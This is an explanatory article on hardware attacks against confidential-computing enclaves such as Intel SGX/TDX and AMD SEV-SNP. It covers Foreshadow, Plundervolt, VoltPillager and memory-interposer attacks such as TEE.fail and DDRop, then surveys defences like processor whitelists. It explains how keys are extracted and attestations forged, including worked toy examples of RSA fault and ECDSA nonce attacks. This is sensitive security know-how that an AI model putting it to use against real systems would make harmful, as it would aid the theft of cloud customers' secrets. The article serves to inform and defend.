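ROCA exploited keys that were weak when generated, whereas Foreshadow stole strong keys from inside Intel SGX enclaves. Foreshadow's attacker needed to run software on the machine but did not need physical access to it. Two research groups discovered the attack independently and published it together in August 2018.

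Foreshadow depends on speculative execution. A modern processor starts running instructions before it has determined whether they are needed or permitted, and discards the results if they should not have run. The program cannot read the discarded results, but they can affect the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data. Cached data loads faster than data from main memory, so a program can detect what is in the cache by timing how long data takes to load.

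The Meltdown attack, published in January 2018, had used this effect to read the operating system's memory. It did not work directly on enclaves, because SGX answers forbidden reads with a dummy value instead of an error, and Meltdown needed the moment before an error takes effect. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues found a way to bring the error back:

1. The attacker controls the operating system and gets the enclave's data into the fastest level of cache, called L1. Memory encryption is no obstacle, because the processor decrypts data before caching it.
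2. He changes the operating system's address tables to mark that page of memory as absent, then tries to read it.
3. The processor will report an error. Before it does, it looks in the L1 cache anyway and passes the enclave's data to the next instructions, skipping the SGX check.
4. Those instructions use the stolen byte to choose one of 256 memory locations and load it. The processor then discards their results, but the chosen location stays in the cache.
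5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations. The fast one gives the value of the byte.

Foreshadow works even if the enclave's code has no bugs. The code doesn't have to be running, because the operating system can bring an enclave page into the L1 cache using SGX's instructions for moving pages in and out of memory.

The researchers used the attack against the enclaves that Intel supplies to run SGX. One of these, the quoting enclave, holds the machine's attestation key. With that key they forged attestation reports that looked genuine to a remote party. To protect users' privacy, Intel had designed SGX signatures to hide which processor had signed, so a customer could not tell a forgery made with one stolen key from a report by any other valid SGX machine.

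Intel updated the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions, to clear the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. The update also gave machines new keys, so that customers could reject reports from machines without the fix. But many Intel processors run two threads at once on each core (hyper-threading), and both threads share the L1 cache. An attacker can use one thread to read enclave data from the cache while the other is still inside the enclave, before the cache is cleared. Fully protecting those processors required turning hyper-threading off, which slowed them somewhat. Intel included the setting in attestation reports so that customers could require it to be off. Intel fixed the flaw in the hardware of later processors.

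The fix covered only this leak. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues used a different cache leak, in an attack called SGAxe, to extract attestation keys from fully updated SGX machines. Intel again had to issue new microcode and keys.

### Plundervolt: a wrong multiplication

Plundervolt, made public in December 2019, alters an enclave's computations rather than reading its data. Processors let privileged software adjust their supply voltage, mainly to save power or run faster. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltages. If the voltage falls too far for the clock speed, the processor stores a wrong result because its circuits have not finished the calculation.

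In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used software to lower the processor's voltage in small steps while an enclave was running. Multiplications began to give wrong results before the computer crashed. SGX checked that nobody had altered the enclave's data in memory, but it did not check arithmetic inside the processor.

In RSA, a single calculation error can reveal the private key. A signature on a message is a number s for which sᵉ and m leave the same remainder when divided by N, where e is a small public number and m is a padded fingerprint of the message. To save time, most software computes s in two parts, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combines them.

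Suppose a fault spoils only the half modulo p, producing a false signature s′. The other half is still right, so q divides s′ᵉ − m. Because the first half is wrong, p doesn't. The only factor that s′ᵉ − m shares with N is therefore q:

gcd(s′ᵉ − m, N) = q

A computer can find the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers almost instantly, even when they are thousands of bits long. The toy key from before has N = 66511 and e = 3. For m = 2335, the correct signature is 100, because 100³ leaves a remainder of 2335 when divided by N. If a fault changes the half modulo 227 from 100 to 101, the joined signature becomes 25298. Its cube leaves a remainder of 47164, and subtracting 2335 gives 44829, which is 153 × 293. The gcd of 44829 and 66511 is 293, so the attacker has q and can divide N by it to get p.

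Cryptographers had known since the 1990s that such faults could expose RSA keys. The usual defence is for the software to verify each signature before releasing it, which takes little computation because the public exponent e is small. Murdock and colleagues showed that this would not be enough for enclaves in general, since programmers can hardly check every multiplication. They also recovered keys for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, and made an enclave miscalculate a memory address so that it wrote data outside its protected area.

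Intel therefore released an update that let computer makers lock the voltage-control interface, and SGX attestation reflected whether they had done so. This stopped the software attack but did not secure the processor's voltage supply itself.

### VoltPillager reopens the case

In *VoltPillager* (2021), Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues examined motherboards on which a separate regulator chip supplies the processor's voltage. The processor sends the regulator instructions over a few wires, and the regulator cannot check where they came from. The team connected a small microcontroller board to those wires and sent its own instructions. With about $30 of equipment, they repeated Plundervolt's key-recovery attacks on machines that had Intel's fix. Jacob and colleagues later used voltage faults similarly against AMD's firmware TPM.

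Intel replied that opening the case to tamper with the hardware was outside SGX's threat model and that the Plundervolt fix was never meant to prevent it. A cloud company that owns the server needs only to buy a microcontroller and open the case to get around the fix, and Chen and colleagues questioned whether customers should rely on SGX to keep secrets from such a company.

### Software attacks on AMD SEV-SNP in 2026

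Three attacks on AMD SEV-SNP in 2026 showed that attackers can still reach some of the same secrets without opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, code-named Milan, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier one, which AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes as mitigated in 2021. That answer is weak because an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and then claim to be running the new version. XCA's *Mior* (2026) gained the ability to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and to forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* leaked data from confidential virtual machines, along with AMD's decrypted microcode, and recovered a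 disk-encryption key from a test machine. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD listed fixes for these two attacks dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior.

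## Devices placed between the processor and its memory

Chen and colleagues' VoltPillager attack used the wires that set a processor's voltage. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 use the wires between the processor and its memory. Each needs an interposer, a circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot that observes or alters the signals between them. The current generation of server memory is DDR5, which follows the older DDR4.

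| Attack | Published | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes |

### What makers gave up to protect more memory

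A processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so an interposer captures only ciphertext. How much an attacker can learn from the ciphertext depends on whether writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext each time. Suppose a program writes zeros to an address, then ones, then zeros again. The ciphertexts below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

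| Data written to the same address | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 9C41 | 9C41 |
| FFFF | 27B8 | E05D |
| 0000 | 9C41 | 3A72 |

With deterministic encryption, the first and third ciphertexts match. Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt either one, but can tell that the memory has gone back to its earlier contents. Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory in this way. In simplified form, the calculation is

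C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the data, E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T is a value that depends on the address. The same data therefore looks different at another address, but nothing in the formula changes between two writes to the same one.

The older version of SGX, for personal computers, encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write. It also guaranteed freshness. The processor has no room for a counter for every piece of memory, so SGX kept the counters in memory too, where an attacker could restore an old counter together with the old data. To prevent this, SGX protected the counters with further counters, arranged in a tree whose top stayed inside the processor. Reading one piece of data could require several more reads to check the tree.

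Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in a poster on their TEE.fail attack that Intel dropped these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. In a tree where each counter covers eight below it, this 2,048-fold increase would add about four levels of checking. Without the tree, servers can protect whole virtual machines at an acceptable speed, but an attacker can compare ciphertexts and put back old ones, which still decrypt correctly at their original addresses.

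### Reading a signing key through its ciphertexts

Earlier research had estimated that equipment for recording memory traffic cost around $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call a vast overestimate. They built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers, which capture digital signals. These are cheap second-hand because they are too slow for modern memory. The attacker therefore has to slow the memory down, which makes the attack easier to notice.

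The TEE.fail interposer monitors only one memory channel, and Intel requires a server to have sixteen channels to enable SGX or TDX. The attacker therefore changes the operating system to send the target data over the monitored channel. He also forces the data out of the processor's cache and pauses the protected program at chosen moments, to match each recorded write with a step in the calculation.

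The most valuable calculation to watch is a signature. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number k, computes a public value r from it, and then computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here h is the fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Everyone can see r, s and h. The equation has two unknowns, k and d, so the signature does not reveal d. But anyone who learns k for one signature can solve for d.

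In a toy example, let n = 101, h = 50, r = 20 and s = 42, and suppose the attacker learns that k = 14. Multiplying s by k gives 588, which leaves a remainder of 83 when divided by 101. Subtracting h gives 33, so 20 × d must leave a remainder of 33 when divided by 101. The only solution below 101 is d = 37.

Programmers protect k with constant-time code, which performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret is. This defeats attackers who measure how long a program takes or observe which memory locations it uses. It does not hide the values that the program writes to memory, and relies on encryption for that.

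To compute r, the program multiplies a point on the curve by k. It first prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, copying the matching table entry into a working area. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 copies. Every copy takes the same time and follows the same steps, but the entry reaches memory as one of only 16 possible ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues compile a dictionary of these ciphertexts and look up each one they record to recover k a few bits at a time. They needed to observe only one signature to obtain an Intel key.

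Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* reports that WireTap's key extraction takes about 45 minutes. Schneier repeats a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", but those three minutes cannot include building and attaching the equipment.

### Forged reports for any machine

WireTap, like Foreshadow seven years earlier, obtained an SGX attestation key. The Hacker News reports that the machine had "fully trusted status", so it was not missing any security update. TEE.fail took a key one step higher in Intel's certificate chain. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) describe that chain in *Proof of Cloud*:

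1. Intel issues a certificate for each processor's provisioning certification key.
2. An Intel enclave uses that key to sign the attestation key of the quoting enclave.
3. The quoting enclave uses the attestation key to sign reports for customers.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from one up-to-date machine. They could then generate an attestation key on any computer, sign it with the stolen key, and use the attestation key to sign reports with any contents. TDX attestation relies on the same SGX enclaves, so the stolen key worked for both SGX and TDX.

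The researchers tried the forgeries on real services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, handles millions of dollars in value each month and uses TDX to keep the operators who assemble blocks of transactions from exploiting what they see. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

The same forgeries undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues attacked applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. A customer of such an application checks a TDX report for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the graphics processor. Because the team could forge TDX reports, they could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They passed both checks while running a language-model service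 and a programming notebook with no TEE protection.

The blockchain network Secret, with a market value of $57 million, stores the same master key in an enclave on each of its validators, the computers that process its transactions. Chuang and colleagues recorded one validator's memory, extracted the private key of its Secret enclave, and used it to obtain the master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have been enough to prevent this attack.

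The results on AMD's servers were narrower. SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe their use, while AMD's separate Secure Processor signs SEV-SNP reports. The team instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it did not prevent the attack because the ciphertext still crosses the wires to the memory module.

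### Redirecting addresses

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a module that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The module is cheap partly because it does not record anything. It alters address signals so that two addresses the processor treats as separate lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can copy a protected page's ciphertext through the second address and put it back later.

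On SGX servers, all enclaves share one memory encryption key, so the attacker can copy a victim's ciphertext, have the operating system reassign the page to his own enclave, and restore the ciphertext there. His enclave then reads the victim's data in plaintext. BadRAM also relied on duplicate addresses, but AMD's start-up check against it does not stop Battering RAM, which creates them while the server is running.

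According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the problem. Intel pointed to the stronger memory protection in some of its Xeon processors. In guidance quoted on the forum Hacker News, Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode, which it lists for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. But Intel also says that Battering RAM was specific to third-generation Xeon machines with DDR4, so their owners would have to buy newer servers to follow this advice.

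### Discarding writes on current servers

DDR5 transmits commands in a different format, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to make the processor read old data. A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors, discards any faulty command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the alert. The old data stays in memory, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

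The $159 covers parts for one system in a production run of ten, but not labour or development. Unlike TEE.fail's equipment, the board is compact, works at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. The team released the designs and firmware as open source.

On Intel TDX, the attack targets page tables, the records that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables and starts each new one by filling a memory page with empty entries. The attacker prepares the page's contents in advance, then discards the firmware's writes so the old ciphertext remains. It decrypts into entries the attacker chose, which let a virtual machine under the attacker's control reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

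The attacker's next step depends on TDX's integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, he can corrupt the control data of another customer's virtual machine. That data includes a debug setting, which production machines keep off because it lets the hypervisor read their memory. He cannot choose the new value, because the victim's data is encrypted under a different key and his change decrypts to random noise. Each attempt still has a 50% chance of switching the setting on, so at least one of five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory unencrypted, and the attacker restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation shows nothing unusual.

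Cryptographic integrity blocks tampering between virtual machines with different keys, but the attacker can still alter his own virtual machine. He can start one containing a backdoor and overwrite its recorded launch measurement with that of a program the customer trusts. The hardware then signs the false measurement with its genuine key.

| What DDRop achieved on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
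|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's virtual machine through debug mode | Yes | No |
| Forge the attestation of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The result is consistent with Intel's technical paper, which promised no protection against physical replay in either mode. It still matters to customers, because an attacker can use a forged report to persuade them to send their data to his machine, without ever touching theirs. The researchers say that no earlier interposer had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

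DDRop also makes confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP reread old data as if it were current. The attack doesn't need a bug in the victim's software, because it uses the hypervisor's normal functions for moving protected memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to forge attestation only on TDX, but stale data can still do harm, such as by letting a virtual machine keep using a permission that its owner had withdrawn.

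### Who can insert an interposer

Intel and AMD responded to Battering RAM as they had to TEE.fail, by saying that physical attacks are out of scope. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access by definition. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain services, many of which adopted TEEs so that users would not have to trust operators. Some of these services let anyone join with a machine in any location, provided its attestation is valid.

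The makers' position is less satisfactory because customers cannot tell whether a server is physically secure. As Rezabek and colleagues point out, an attestation report identifies the processor and its software but contains no evidence that the machine is somewhere safe from physical attack. Such attacks can now be carried out with equipment costing less than $1,000, so services can no longer dismiss the danger, as some had, by arguing that the attacks need costly equipment and a controlled laboratory.

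These attacks are still hard for an outsider to carry out. DDRop requires one brief visit to install the board, plus control of the server's hypervisor or operating system and its start-up firmware. After the visit, the attacker can do everything through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a data-center technician, someone who tampers with modules during delivery, or an official with legal power to compel access. Taking over the hypervisor remotely or getting into the server room is not enough on its own. A dishonest operator has both physical access and control of the software from the start, as does anyone who buys a server to forge attestations at home.

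### Restoring freshness

The direct remedy is to bring back encryption whose ciphertext changes with every write and a check that data is current. Changing ciphertext would by itself defeat the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail, but it would not stop attackers from replaying old data. Both changes require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode.

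New hardware would face the same problems that led makers to drop the counters. Counters take up memory and take time to check, which affects every customer, including those who trust their cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that scales without losing these guarantees. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the older SGX partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

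### Accepting only known processors

Meanwhile, customers can be stricter about whose attestations they accept. A manufacturer can revoke a processor's certificate, but only after someone discovers that its key was stolen, and a careful thief leaves no sign of the theft. DDRop's forgeries are even harder to catch this way because they involve no stolen key.

Customers can instead use a whitelist, rejecting every processor that isn't on an approved list. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a forged report fails unless the attacker got the key from a listed chip. But the list has to come from someone who knows where the machines are. A blockchain network that lets strangers join freely would give up part of its purpose by adopting one.

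The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared public registry that matches processors with physical locations. Sakurai describes its admission process as burdensome because members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and additions require a majority vote. He proposes a simpler scheme, TEE Anchor, in which each organisation signs certificates for the identification numbers of its own processors. A customer performs the usual attestation, then checks that the organisation has certified the number in the report. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

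Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on rented TDX and SGX machines. It also supports SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although he tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed. Chip makers have related schemes that cover only their own products. AMD can give a cloud provider signing keys that identify the provider in SEV-SNP reports. Intel calls physical attacks out of scope but has proposed owner-signed certificates as a countermeasure.

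### Proving that a machine stands in a data center

Rezabek and colleagues link the attestation to a TPM in the host server. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as part of its fleet, and the customer checks that the TPM's record of the software matches the Intel TDX report. This check is meant to stop an operator from running the work on a machine at home while presenting evidence from one in a data center. The researchers built a working version with TDX on Google's cloud. The method does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which records too little about software loaded after launch.

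Sakurai objects that using a TPM brings in the weaknesses of TPMs. It is also slower. He cites measurements from the same project of about 550 milliseconds for a signed statement from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM. His certificates avoid that delay but prove less about the present. They show that an organisation once registered a chip and has not revoked it, so a stolen server would keep passing the check until somebody updated the list.

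Both schemes depend on the data center's owner being honest. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a large provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. The argument is reasonable when customers distrust only a small company that rents its machines from a large cloud provider. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the certified machines, and leaves the organisation responsible for guarding those machines and checking its suppliers. A certificate signed by the cloud provider gives no assurance to a customer who fears the provider itself, or who fears a government that can order it to install an interposer.
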